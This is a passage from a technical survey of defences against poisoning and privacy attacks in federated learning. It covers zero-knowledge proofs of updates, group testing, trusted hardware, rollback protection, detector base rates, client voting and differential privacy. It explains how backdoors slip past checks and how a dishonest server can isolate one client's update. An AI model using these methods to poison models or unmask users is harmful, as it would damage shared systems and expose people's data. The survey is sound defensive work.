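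*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents a system of the same name that can check more than an update's length. The server publishes a test that every update must pass, which can be any test of a single update that uses only additions and multiplications. Each client splits its update, and a proof that it passes the test, into shares for the other clients, who check the proof together under the server's supervision. No small group of clients can read the update. The server drops any update that fails and adds up the rest. With 100 clients, 10% of them sending poisoned updates, a model for recognizing handwritten digits reached the same accuracy as one trained without an attack, and each round took 2.4 seconds.

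EIFFeL is hard to scale to many clients. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) calculate in *Armadillo* that each client's work in EIFFeL grows with the square of the number of clients, and the server's work grows with the cube. Going from 100 clients to 1,000 would give each client about 100 times as much work and the server about 1,000 times as much.

Armadillo checks only the length of the update and its largest entry, as do two earlier systems, RoFL and ACORN. The table shows the Armadillo paper's comparison for n clients.

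| System | What a client proves | Growth in a regular client's work | Rounds of messages | If a client cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Any public test of one update | n² | 4 | Server removes it |
| RoFL | Length and largest entry | log n | 6 | Server must abort |
| ACORN-robust | Length and largest entry | Slightly more than log n | 6 + log n | Server removes it |
| Armadillo | Length and largest entry | Depends on committee size | 3 | Server removes it |

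If the server cannot remove a cheating client and has to abort instead, as in RoFL, an attacker can stop training by sending an invalid proof in every round it joins. Rounds with more clients are more likely to include such an attacker.

The number of message rounds matters because the server has to wait for slow phones in each one. With 1,000 clients, ACORN-robust needs 9 to 13 rounds. Armadillo always needs three, although its clients do about 1.6 times as much computing. Each extra client adds a few milliseconds of work for Armadillo's server, because it can check many proofs together and checks them individually only if the combined check fails.

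Ma and colleagues chose settings for up to 5,000 clients per round, of whom at most 5% are malicious and 5% drop out. Each entry of an update, after rounding, must lie between −6 and 6, so the largest possible sum is 30,000. This is small enough to avoid wrapping around, which happens beyond about 32,768 in either direction. Without the proof, one client could enter a value more than 5,000 times the limit.

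### Why a valid proof doesn't show good intent

A proof of length restores the limit of mS/n that clipping puts on malicious clients, even though the server never sees their updates. But the proof doesn't show an update's direction. If the update (3, 4) would improve the model, (−3, −4) would make it worse, yet both have length 5 and their proofs are equally valid.

An attacker who stays within the limit in every round can still use the methods described earlier, such as pushing the model in a consistent direction or planting a backdoor gradually. In data poisoning, the phone trains as instructed on poisoned data and produces a valid proof for a harmful update.

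EIFFeL's more general tests can catch more attacks. For instance, a server with some trustworthy public data could require every update to point in roughly the same direction as an update computed from that data. But the test has to be public, so attackers can check their updates in advance and send only those that pass. A test that examines each update separately also can't replace the median or Krum, which compare clients with each other.

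The proofs can put privacy at risk. In Armadillo, committee members who receive faulty data from a client can file a complaint with enough information for the server to verify it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious server could tamper with what it forwards from an honest client, and that the resulting complaint would reveal the key to part of that client's encrypted data. They therefore promise privacy only if the server follows the protocol. They note that RoFL claims to protect clients from a malicious server without formally proving it.

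### Finding attackers through overlapping groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies group testing to secure aggregation. Doctors can use group testing to run fewer blood tests. They mix samples from several people, and if the mixed sample is negative, none of those people has the disease.

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 another. The server sees only the sum of each group's updates and tests the model that sum produces. If the first group's model is bad and the second's is good, the server can clear clients 2, 3 and 5, and the attacker must be 1 or 4. If both models are bad, the simplest explanation is that client 2, which is in both groups, is the attacker, although each group could have its own attacker.

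FedGT has the server test each group's model on 100 of the server's own examples. It clusters the groups by their models' performance and parameter similarity, and treats the best-performing cluster as free of malicious clients. It then calculates which clients are most likely to be malicious, allowing for some wrong test results. It excludes these clients and trains with the rest using ordinary secure aggregation.

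The largest FedGT experiment had 30 clients, six of them malicious, in 12 overlapping groups of six. A randomly chosen group of six has a 23% chance of containing no attackers, so on average fewer than three of the 12 groups would have none. The better of FedGT's two versions still performed almost as well as an ideal server that knew who the attackers were, whether the attackers relabelled one class as another or changed all their labels. The comparison method, a robust average that works with secure aggregation, did about as well as FedGT when the attackers changed all their labels, but worse when they relabelled one class.

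This weakened privacy considerably. Ordinary secure aggregation would have hidden each update among 29 others, but the groups hid it among only five. Overlapping groups can be even riskier, because the server can subtract one sum from another. If one group contained A, B and C and another contained only A and B, the difference would be C's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose the groups so that no combination of sums isolates fewer than six clients.

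FedGT can also exclude honest clients. In a test with 15 clients, each had photos of skin lesions, as a hospital might, and five malicious clients labelled melanomas as harmless moles. Without a defence, the model made the same mistake for 39% of melanomas. One version of FedGT reduced this to 18%, but average accuracy across all types of lesion fell from 60% to 55% because the server had excluded too many honest clients with unusual data. The other version reduced the mistakes to 23%, with an average accuracy of 61%.

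The experiments covered only clients that trained on false data, and the server tested the groups in one round. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest telling clients in advance how the server will form the groups. A more careful attacker could then send honest updates in the test round and attack later. Repeating the test would make this harder, but each test adds traffic. With 12 groups of six, 30 clients send 72 updates instead of 30.

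The server also needs examples that reveal the attack, which it won't have for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. And in a system with a large number of phones, identifying an attacker would achieve little, because the same phone might never be selected again.

### Surrounding a client with fake ones

Secure aggregation hides an update only if the server doesn't know the others. Suppose the server runs A and B in the first example. It knows they sent 3 and 5, so if the sum is 7, it can work out that C sent −1. With 300 clients, the server would need to run 299 of them, which is easy if they are only programs. Gilbert argues that this undermines the whole purpose of the protocol, because a server that clients don't trust with their data might also lie about who is taking part.

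Bonawitz and colleagues recognised this danger and proposed a public registry of keys. Each client registers a key, and other clients use the registry to check who signed a message. The server then can't impersonate registered clients, but it can still collude with some of them or register clients of its own.

It can also choose whom to select. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Lotto*, point out that even if 99% of 100,000 clients are honest, the other 1,000 are more than enough to fill a round of a few hundred. The server doesn't need to control every client but one. If s clients take part and t shares are needed to recover a secret, it is enough to control

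x ≥ 2t − s

With s = 300 and t = 201, the server colludes with 102 clients. It divides the 198 honest clients into two sets of 99. It tells one set that the victim dropped out and receives 99 shares of the victim's secret key. It tells the other set that the victim's update arrived and receives 99 shares of the victim's private seed. The colluding clients supply the other 102 shares of each, so the server can remove all the victim's masks. Signing the list of arrived updates doesn't help, because the colluding clients can sign both versions.

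If the server picked 300 clients at random from these 100,000, it would get about three colluding ones on average and almost never 102. Lotto therefore takes the choice away from the server. Each client uses its secret key and public information about the round to calculate a random number, which determines whether it takes part. The client also produces a proof that other clients can check. Lotto made rounds less than 10% longer in tests.

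Lotto keeps the share of colluding clients in a round close to their share of the population, but it doesn't limit that population share. If the server could register 900,000 fake clients alongside 100,000 honest ones, about 90% of the clients in each round would be fake. The registry therefore has to make it difficult for the server to register fake clients, just as attestation has to make it difficult for outsiders.

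Dishonest clients can weaken privacy even if there are too few of them to unmask anyone. In some systems, each client adds part of the random noise that differential privacy requires. Jiang and colleagues simulated 700 clients, with 70 taking part in each of 50 rounds. When 40% of the participants left out their noise, the privacy loss reached 11.8, when it should have been at most 6.

Gilbert proposes that each client add enough noise to its update to hide its data without relying on anyone else. A large number of clients helps because averaging their updates reduces the noise. If the noise in each update has a standard deviation of 1, this falls to 0.06 in the average of 300 updates and to 0.01 in the average of 10,000. But the noise would also make a malicious update easier to disguise.

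### Sending different models to different clients

A dishonest server can isolate a client's update without fake clients or collusion by sending the other clients a model that makes their updates predictable.

A ReLU neuron activates only when the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias exceeds zero. If the server sets the bias to −1,000, ordinary inputs will never activate the neuron, so training won't change it. The server can send a model with such neurons to 299 clients and a normal model to the victim. The 299 updates are then zero for those neurons, so the sum for them is the victim's update. The server can recover training examples from it by dividing weight changes by bias changes, just as it could without masks.

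The protocol works as designed throughout this attack. The clients are all real, the masks cancel out, and the server learns only the sum. Adding clients doesn't help, because zero updates from 9,999 other clients hide the victim's update no better than zero updates from 299.

Clients can prevent the attack by making sure that they all received the same model. For example, each could calculate a short fingerprint of its model and include that in the seed of every shared mask. Two clients with different models would then generate different masks, which wouldn't cancel out, and the server would get a meaningless sum. This doesn't protect them from a harmful model that the server sends to everyone, so clients also need some way to check what the server's software is doing.

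## Checking updates inside trusted hardware

Clients can check the server's software if it runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Secure aggregation gives the server only a sum, whereas a program in a TEE can decrypt each update, examine it and release only the aggregate. If client C sends −40 instead of −1, the program can, in principle, clip or reject that update without anyone at the company learning what A, B or C sent.

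Before it uploads anything, the phone checks that the server is running the approved program inside a genuine TEE. When the program starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with the chip's own key. The signed report also contains a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the TEE. The phone checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, compares the fingerprint with that of the approved code, and encrypts its data with the public key. If the operator had changed even one line of the program, the fingerprint would differ and the phone would not upload its data. In device attestation, the roles are reversed, and the phone proves to the server that it is genuine.

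### Google's ledger

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system in which one protected program, the ledger, holds the decryption keys for all uploads, and other protected programs process the uploads. Each upload carries an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it, in what order and how many times. The ledger releases a key only to a program that the policy lists. Because the ledger verifies everything else, the phone has to verify only the ledger and the policy.

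The number of uses matters because the last program adds random noise to the result to guarantee differential privacy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, an operator who could run the same sum 400 times with fresh noise could average the results and reduce the standard deviation to 0.1. The ledger prevents this by recording every use. It keeps these records with the private keys, so restarting it to erase the records would also destroy the keys and make the uploads unreadable.

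Google publishes the source code, and anyone can build it and compare fingerprints. It also records the approved ledger programs and policies in a public log, which is run by an independent non-profit, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Phones can reject anything that isn't in the log, so an outsider who monitors it can list every program that might process any phone's data. Someone still has to read the code. Phones could also require an independent auditor's signature, but according to Eichner and colleagues, Google's production system didn't use this option.

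### What robustness to fake clients means

Eichner and colleagues write that their design makes private learning robust to Sybil attacks. They mean the privacy attack described earlier, in which the server surrounds one real client with fake ones.

In Google's design, the protected program clips every update to a maximum length S and adds enough noise to hide any one of them. Suppose 299 fake clients send 0 and the real client sends +0.3. If S is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the server might receive 2.1, which reveals little about whether the real client sent +0.3 or −0.5. The amount of noise depends on S, not on how many clients are honest, so the protection holds even if every other client is fake.

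The guarantee protects the real client's data but not the model, because the same 299 fake clients could each send +0.5 instead of 0 and push the model as far as clipping allows.

### What Google and Meta run in the hardware

Google first used this design to find new words for Gboard, as Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) explain in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. Phones upload words that are missing from their dictionaries. One protected step limits how many words each phone can contribute and starts adding up the counts. Another step finishes the totals, adds noise and drops words whose counts fall below a threshold. The system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

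It also gave a much stronger privacy guarantee. One phone's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 3 per week, apart from a small allowance for rare failures. In the previous method, phones added the noise themselves, and the guarantee against a server that read individual reports allowed a factor of about 22,000 per day.

Google's Recorder app followed in October 2025. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a language model with 4 billion parameters runs inside the TEE and sorts transcripts of recordings by topic. The recordings come from people who have agreed to help improve the app. Only noisy totals for each topic leave the TEE.

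In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* described model training on such hardware as a promising next step. By September 2026, Daly and colleagues had reported that Google was training production models for Gboard this way.

Meta uses trusted execution environments to compute statistics in a system based on Papaya. In *Federated Analytics in Practice*, Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues (2024) tested it on nearly 100 million Android phones. A phone verifies the protected program, then sends its figures anonymously over an encrypted connection. The program adds them to a running total and immediately discards the individual report. It later adds noise and removes categories with too few contributors. In the test, the reports covered about 85% of the available data within 16 hours and more than 96% within four days.

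Inside the trusted hardware, Google's system can run almost any program that the access policy names. Meta deliberately limits its protected program to summing reports, applying a threshold and adding noise, so that outsiders can audit it more easily. This simpler program doesn't keep individual reports, so it can't compare them with one another.

The processing steps that Google and Meta describe for these deployments protect privacy, and none of them tests for poisoned contributions. Some still limit attackers. For example, the cap on words per phone prevents one phone from filling Gboard's list with made-up words. But this protection weakens quickly as an attacker adds phones. If one phone can change a result's probability by a factor of 3, ten phones can change it by a factor of up to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

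Gboard's new training system also prevents attackers from altering updates directly, such as by reversing them or multiplying them by 30, because the protected program computes the updates from the uploaded data. MPAF and PoisonedFL, which send altered updates, therefore wouldn't work in their original form. Data poisoning still would, because an attacker can upload invented text. Daly and colleagues present the change as a gain in privacy and efficiency, not as a defence against poisoning.

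### Why adding a poisoning check is difficult

Recorder shows that trusted hardware can run a language model on a single transcript, so it can also measure the length or direction of a single update. However, such checks can conflict with the privacy guarantee.

Outsiders can verify the guarantee only if they can read the code that provides it. If that code includes the poisoning test, attackers can try out their updates against it in advance, as with EIFFeL. Eichner and colleagues allow secret code if it processes one client's data at a time and keeps nothing between clients. Otherwise the code could replace everybody's data with copies of one person's, and the noise would no longer hide that person. A secret test that checks each update on its own could meet these conditions. The median, Krum and FoolsGold compare clients, so they would have to be in the public code.

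Some of these rules would also need far more noise than averaging does. If every update has a length of at most S, changing one of them moves the average of n updates by at most 2S/n. Krum uses a single client's update as its result, so changing one update can make it choose a different client's, which moves the result by up to 2S. In the worst case, hiding one client's influence on Krum takes n times as much noise as hiding it in an average, or 300 times as much with 300 clients. Adding clients reduces the noise needed for an average but not the worst-case noise needed for Krum.

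Protecting clients against faulty hardware can also prevent the TEE from checking their individual updates. In the one-message system that Gascón and Raykova announced, even the program in the TEE can decrypt only the total. An operator who wanted to check individual updates would again need zero-knowledge proofs.

### Withholding updates and rewinding the server

The operator still controls everything that enters and leaves the TEE. It can't read or alter an encrypted update, but it can withhold one. It can also stop a protected program and restart it from an old saved state, an attack called rollback. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an operator could use both methods against federated learning.

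Wu and colleagues simulated an operator who let through updates from only 20 of 50 selected clients. Accuracy on small photographs (CIFAR10) was 72%, compared with 86.6% with their defence in place. When the operator withheld updates from clients that had pictures of one particular class, such as trucks, accuracy on that class was 12.5%, compared with 84% with the defence. This operator knew which clients to exclude. They suggest that an operator who didn't know could find out by rewinding the round, leaving out different clients and comparing the resulting models.

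Withholding honest updates, like blocking them on the network, raises the malicious clients' share of the remaining updates, perhaps beyond what a robust aggregation rule inside the TEE can tolerate.

Rollback can expose single updates as well. Suppose the program averages k updates and releases the result, G₁. The operator rewinds it, withholds client C's update and gets a second average, G₂. Then

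C's update = k · G₁ − (k − 1) · G₂

With the updates +0.3, +0.5 and −0.1 from the first example, G₁ is 0.233 and G₂ is 0.4, so the operator calculates 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. The operator can repeat this for every client, using one rewind for each.

Krum releases one client's update unchanged. The operator can find out whose it is by leaving out clients one at a time until the result changes, then exclude that client and start again. Exposing all k clients this way takes at most k(k − 1)/2 attempts, or 1,225 for 50 clients, because the attempts at each stage add up. Wu and colleagues give an upper limit of (k − 1)!, which multiplies the attempts instead and would be impossibly many for 50 clients.

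Google's ledger blocks these repeated calculations by counting how often a program uses each upload. Wu and colleagues agree that the 2024 design resists them but classify it as vulnerable to an operator who withholds updates.

Their remedy, DIST-FL, divides control among several servers, each with its own TEE. With nine servers, it tolerates up to four dishonest ones. One server leads the round and tells the others which updates it has received, and the others send it any it is missing. The leader can combine the updates only after five servers have confirmed, so at least one of the five is honest. The servers then record the result in a shared ledger that no single server can roll back.

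The researchers ran the system on 50 cloud machines with protected processors. These machines hosted up to 3,400 simulated clients, with at most 50 taking part in any round. The server-side tests used between four and nine servers. Training took about 2,350 seconds, compared with 1,210 on a single protected server. The time per round barely changed between 20 and 50 clients, but the researchers didn't test larger rounds.

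The defence assumes that most of the servers are honest, so nine servers under one company's control would give little protection against that company. Wu and colleagues also say that standard robust aggregation inside the TEE can readily stop malicious clients, but the attacks by Baruch, Lai and Neves got past several such rules.

### Letting clients audit the server

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) uses clients instead of extra servers to detect rollback. Before the protected program can release a round's result, it must send a fingerprint of the training history so far to a group of clients that act as auditors. Each auditor checks that the program is genuine and signs only if it hasn't already signed for the same point in the history. The program picks the next round's auditors at random, so the server can't choose clients it controls.

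Suppose the program needs signatures from 86 of 129 auditors. To continue from the same point in two different ways, the server would need 172 signatures, so at least 43 auditors would have to sign twice, which honest auditors refuse to do. If 10% of clients are corrupt, a random group of 129 contains about 13 corrupt auditors on average and almost never as many as 43. Up to 43 auditors can also drop out without stopping the round.

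Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that 129 auditors are enough to keep the chance of a successful attack at any point in 10,000 rounds to at most one in 100 million. This assumes that 10% of clients are corrupt, 10% drop out and all are initially available. For each audit, the client downloads about 5 kilobytes and sends back 64 bytes.

The number of auditors hardly depends on the number of clients, so each client's share of the auditing work shrinks as the population grows. With 10 million clients, 10,000 rounds require 1.29 million audits, or about one for every eight clients. With 100 million clients, it would be one for every 78.

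The method needs a trustworthy list of clients' public keys, in which fake clients are a limited minority. It also gives each client a lasting identity, which Google's phone system was designed to avoid. If only half of the clients are available and all the corrupt ones are among them, the corrupt share of potential auditors doubles to 20%, so the program needs more auditors. The auditors verify only how the server runs the training, so they would not detect a poisoned update.

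### Who has to be trusted instead

Clients have to trust the company that runs an ordinary server, whereas with a TEE they rely mainly on the chip's manufacturer and on the people who write and inspect the public code. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy fails only if the hardware has a weakness and somebody with access to the system exploits it. But the company that runs the data centre may be in the best position to do that.

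Their threat model excludes physical attacks on the machine, such as reading signals between the processor and its memory, and they know of no way to prevent these. An attack that revealed the contents of memory could let the operator read clients' data or subtract the noise from the result. If the attack revealed the key that signs the processor's reports, the operator could run a different program and phones would still accept it as the approved one.

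Software on the same machine can also learn secrets from how long the protected program takes or which parts of memory it uses. Eichner and colleagues had not added specific protections against such leaks to their programs. Gascón and Raykova write that researchers regularly find new leaks and expect this to continue. A poisoning check could create another. For example, if it took longer to process suspicious updates, the operator could work out which clients had sent them.

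A failure could affect many clients at once, because one ledger protects the uploads of a whole population. It would also expose training data, whereas a failure in Gboard's older system would expose only updates. Google limits the damage by deleting decryption keys after a set time.

Checking updates inside a TEE doesn't make clients more trustworthy. Eichner and colleagues note that TEEs are not widely available on phones, so the server can't use them to check how most clients produced their data. Daly and colleagues mention an exception, Intel's OpenFL, which can run training in TEEs on the clients' machines and verify the code before accepting an update. Like Sentinel, OpenFL doesn't stop clients from training on false data.

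### What checking each update would cost

A TEE can check updates with ordinary arithmetic, which takes far less computation than having clients prove facts about hidden numbers. The amount of computation depends on whether the program examines each update separately or compares updates with each other. The figures in the table are for updates with 1.4 million parameters, as in the early Gboard model, four bytes per parameter and a processor that does 10 billion multiplications per second.

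| Clients per round | Data to decrypt | Measuring every update's length | Comparing every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.7 gigabytes | 0.04 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 6,500 | 36 gigabytes | 0.9 seconds | 49 minutes |
| 65,000 | 364 gigabytes | 9 seconds | 82 hours |

These times cover only the multiplications. In preliminary measurements, Eichner and colleagues found that TEEs slow data-heavy programs more than calculation-heavy ones, so loading and decrypting the updates could take longer than measuring them. Several protected machines can share the work, each measuring its own updates and passing on a single sum. But to compare every pair of updates, the machines would also have to exchange individual updates over encrypted connections.

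## What monitoring is feasible with thousands or millions of clients

A server that can examine every update must still decide how to handle the suspicious ones, and in a large system most of those will come from honest clients.

Suppose 100 of a million clients are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious clients and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, a far lower false-alarm rate than FLDetector's. It flags 95 attackers and 9,999 honest clients, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. In general,

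share of alarms that are right = M · D / (M · D + (1 − M) · F)

where M is the compromised fraction, D is the share of attackers the detector catches and F is the share of honest clients it flags. The table shows what happens to the same detector when the number of attackers stays at 100 and the population grows.

| Population (N) | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged | Alarms that are right |
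|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 million | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10 million | 95 | 99,999 | 0.1% |

If attackers instead make up a constant share of the population, the last column stays the same at every size, but the number of wrongly flagged clients grows. For half of the alarms to be correct in a system of a million clients, the detector could flag at most about one in 10,500 honest clients.

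A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. Two such tests in a row would flag 90 attackers and about 100 honest clients. But an honest user who writes in an uncommon language will probably look unusual in both tests, and a federated system running on phones may be unable to find the same client again.

### Banning, dropping and down-weighting

A permanent ban is a poor response to an unreliable alarm. If a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate examined an honest hospital in each of 500 rounds, and its errors were independent, it would have a more than 99% chance of flagging that hospital at least once. In a network of 50 hospitals, someone can call the flagged hospital to investigate, but that isn't possible with 10,000 anonymous phones.

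A detector that is useless for accusing people can still be a good filter, because ignoring a suspicious update for one round is much safer than accusing its sender. In the example with a million clients, if all of them report and the server drops every update it flags, it loses 1% of the honest updates, while the attackers' share of the updates it uses falls from 0.01% to 0.0005%.

Halving the weight of suspicious updates instead of dropping them reduces the attackers' share only to about 0.005%, but it lets honest clients with unusual data keep some influence. False alarms aren't randomly distributed across clients. If the server flags the same few thousand speakers of a minority language every time, dropping their updates has the same effect as banning them.

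All this assumes the detector catches 95% of attackers. The rule that caught only 3.5% of malicious updates in tests by Lai and colleagues would leave the attackers' share almost unchanged, whatever the server did with flagged updates.

### What it costs to examine updates

Clipping takes far less computation than comparing every pair of updates, as it does in protected hardware. The table also covers memory use and a much larger model, assuming a round of 5,000 updates and four bytes per parameter.

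| | 1.4 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications to measure every length | 7 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10¹² |
| Multiplications to compare every pair | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Memory to hold all updates | 28 gigabytes | 20 terabytes |
| Memory to hold only their sum | 5.6 megabytes | 4 gigabytes |

A graphics processor that does 10 trillion multiplications per second could compare every pair of updates in about two seconds for the small model and 21 minutes for the large one. Memory is the bigger problem for the large model. A server that only clips updates can add each one to a running sum and then delete it, while a server that compares pairs has to keep all the updates or load them repeatedly.

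One ordinary server could do the whole comparison for a model the size of an early Gboard model. The main obstacle today is that secure aggregation and protected hardware hide the updates from the operator.

A rule that needs more computation can also produce a worse model. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared rules on small photographs (CIFAR10) with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Plain averaging and norm clipping both reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2%, the median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%.

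### Watching devices and rounds

An operator who can't read individual updates can still monitor how the system behaves. Google's 2019 system logged technical data, including how often and how long phones trained and how much memory they used. The server recorded how many phones it accepted and rejected, how long each phase took and how much data moved. Bonawitz and colleagues write that automatic monitors raised an alert when any of these figures changed substantially.

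The system also turned each training session into a short string of symbols, one for each step, and counted how often each string occurred. A failed upload after successful training pointed to a network problem, and a failure right after loading the model pointed to a problem with the model. Google's engineers used these records to discover that some phones were training when they shouldn't have been and that more phones were dropping out than expected.

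Such statistics could expose a careless attacker. If 20,000 fake clients joined a service with 10 million active phones, the total would rise by only 0.2%. But if they all claimed to be the same phone model, and only 5,000 real users had that model, its count would jump from 5,000 to 25,000. A sudden rise in dropouts in one region could also reveal that someone was blocking updates there.

An attacker who spreads its fake clients over many phone models and copies normal training times would escape notice, because each phone reports its own type and training time. These statistics also don't show what an update does to the shared model. They use little bandwidth, but Bonawitz and colleagues write that using them to keep training from disturbing users took a substantial part of their engineering effort.

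### Testing the combined model

After each round, the operator can check the new model's accuracy and its loss, a finer measure of how wrong its predictions are. Testing on held-out data, which clients did not use for training, shows whether the model works on new examples. Google's system can send phones an evaluation task instead of a training task, so the test data, like the training data, can stay on the phones.

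How small a change such a test can reveal depends on the number of examples. If the accuracy is a and the test uses k independent examples, the typical random error is

√(a(1 − a) / k)

Having many clients is a clear advantage when measuring accuracy, because more test examples reduce the standard error. With 80% accuracy and 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so a one-point drop would be just about noticeable. If 6,500 phones each tested 100 examples, the error would be about 0.05 points, though somewhat larger in practice because examples from one phone resemble each other.

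But it isn't enough to reveal a narrow backdoor like the earlier one, which affects one input in 10,000 and lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The operator would need 64 million examples for that drop to be twice the random error, and the examples would have to include the affected inputs with correct labels.

Measuring accuracy separately for each class or language makes the test more sensitive. If an attack lowers overall accuracy by 0.01 points, and all the affected inputs belong to a group that makes up 1% of the data, accuracy within that group falls by one point. About 6,400 examples from the group are enough to detect this drop, and a test set of about 640,000 examples would contain that many. However, the operator has to know which groups to separate, and testing many groups causes more false alarms because accuracy in each group varies randomly.

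Malicious phones can also report false results. If each phone's report counts equally and must be between 0% and 100%, a share M of the phones can change the average by at most M. If 0.01% of phones are malicious, they can change it by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to hide general damage but enough to hide the narrow backdoor.

### Letting clients vote on the model

Besides reporting accuracy, clients can vote on each new model, as *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) proposes. The server sends ten randomly chosen clients the new model and about 20 earlier ones that it has accepted. Each client runs them all on its own data and counts each model's mistakes by class, such as how many cars it misses and how many other things it labels as birds. If these counts change much more with the new model than they did between earlier ones, the client votes to reject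 it. If five clients vote to reject, the server discards the round and continues from the previous model.

This works with secure aggregation because clients see only combined models. The tests used 100 clients for small photographs and 3,550 for handwritten characters. In the main tests with these settings, clients rejected every poisoned model and at most about 3% of honest ones, even though no client had examples of the backdoor. When the attacker adjusted its update until the update looked normal on the attacker's own data, clients still caught at least 89% of the attacks.

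Detection depends heavily on settings such as the number of earlier models clients receive. When clients received about ten instead of 20, they missed every attack on the handwritten characters. Malicious clients can also vote, which further limits the defense. In the worst case, about half of the honest clients misjudged a model, so the system tolerates only about three malicious clients among ten. If attackers control 1% of the population, a random group of ten contains four or more malicious clients about twice in a million rounds. If they control 10%, this happens in about 1.3% of rounds. These chances hardly depend on the size of the population.

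The main overhead is downloading the earlier models, about 200 megabytes per voting client. The researchers expect compression to reduce this to 20 megabytes. Without compression, a group of ten voting clients would download 2 gigabytes per round, whether the system had a thousand clients or a billion.

Rejecting whole rounds produces fewer false alarms per correct alarm than flagging individual clients. With 300 clients per round and 0.01% of the population malicious, about 89 of 3,000 rounds include an attacker. If voters rejected all of these rounds and 3% of the honest ones, which is 87 rounds, about half of the alarms would be correct.

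With 6,500 clients per round, however, nearly half of the rounds would contain an attacker. Rejecting all of those rounds would nearly double the training time, and each rejection would usually throw away about 6,500 honest updates to remove one malicious one. In practice, voters would probably not notice a single clipped update in such a large round. Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe against an attack in which one client replaces the whole model, but clipping would largely prevent that attack. BaFFLe compares each change with recent ones, so a backdoor that builds up over hundreds of rounds, like Neves's MIGO, might never cause a suspicious jump.

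In *CrowdGuard*, which presents their own defence, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) found that a backdoor still worked 80% of the time against BaFFLe. The comparison may be unfair to BaFFLe, because they began the test after 100 rounds of training, followed by 30 rounds without attacks. Andreina and colleagues waited more than 500 rounds, until the model had begun to settle.

CrowdGuard has clients inspect each other's individual models instead of the combined one. Clients examine the values inside each neural network as well as its answers, because an attacker can make the answers to ordinary inputs look normal more easily than the internal values. The inspection runs in protected hardware on the clients' machines so that nobody can copy another client's model. The server then groups the votes to exclude dishonest ones.

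In tests with up to 100 clients, almost half of them malicious, CrowdGuard identified every client correctly in every round except the first. It accepted all the models in that round, but those early attacks had no lasting effect. The defence's designers reported these results, and an attack they did not anticipate might do better.

Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard mainly for organisations. Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds in protected hardware. At that speed, one client would need about 2.7 hours to check 6,500 models, and it would have to download 36 gigabytes if each model had 1.4 million parameters. A phone could check only a small selection, and most phones can't run the inspection in protected hardware.

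### Staged release and rollback

A finished model can still go through the live tests and staged release described earlier. If a keyboard app has 10 million users, a 1% trial includes 100,000 people, which is enough to show whether they accept fewer suggestions or correct more words than before. The trial delays the release but protects the other 99% from a model that performs worse overall, although it may miss a backdoor.

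When a problem appears, the operator can go back to an earlier model. BaFFLe goes back only one round, but an operator who discovers a backdoor weeks after it was planted needs a much older copy. Keeping the model from each of 3,000 rounds takes only 17 gigabytes if it has 1.4 million parameters, but 12 terabytes if it has a billion. The copies contain no individual client's update.

Rollback also discards the updates from honest clients. At the pace of Google's Japanese keyboard model, going back a week would undo about 550 rounds of training. The operator needs to know when the attack began, has to send the older model to every phone that received the bad one, and may face the same attackers when training resumes. If the attackers took part from the start, there may be no clean version to restore.

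### Limiting influence without finding anyone

Clipping works without identifying the attacker. Adding random noise to the clipped sum extends its protection to a limit on what any one client can change about the finished model. Differential privacy states the limit as

P(result with the client) ≤ e^ε · P(result without the client) + δ

for every possible result, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss and δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare failures. People normally use this formula to protect a client's secrets. But "result" can also mean "a model with a working backdoor", and then the formula limits how much one malicious client can raise the chance of getting one.

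With m colluding clients, e^ε becomes e^(mε), and δ also grows. Suppose a particular backdoor has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing without any attackers. The table shows the highest chance that the guarantee allows if we ignore δ.

| Attackers | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 1.1 in a million |
| 10 | 2.2% | 2.7 in a million |
| 100 | No limit | 2.2% |

"No limit" means only that the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The attack may still fail.

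Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 takes roughly ten times as much noise, but if each round also includes ten times as many clients, the average contains no more noise than before. Larger rounds can therefore protect against more malicious clients at the same accuracy. This helps against an attacker who controls a fixed number of clients, but not against one who controls a fixed share, because the number of malicious clients then grows as fast as the protection improves.

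Published privacy guarantees don't necessarily apply to attackers. Gboard's earlier guarantee, for instance, didn't cover clients that bypassed the timer on their phones.

This approach also fails against large groups in experiments. In a test by Rieger and colleagues with 45% of the clients malicious, a defence based on differential privacy left a backdoor's success rate at 80%, the same as with no defence, and cut ordinary accuracy from 61.5% to 50.6%. Clipping and noise are better suited to systems where attackers are rare.

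### What an independent comparison found

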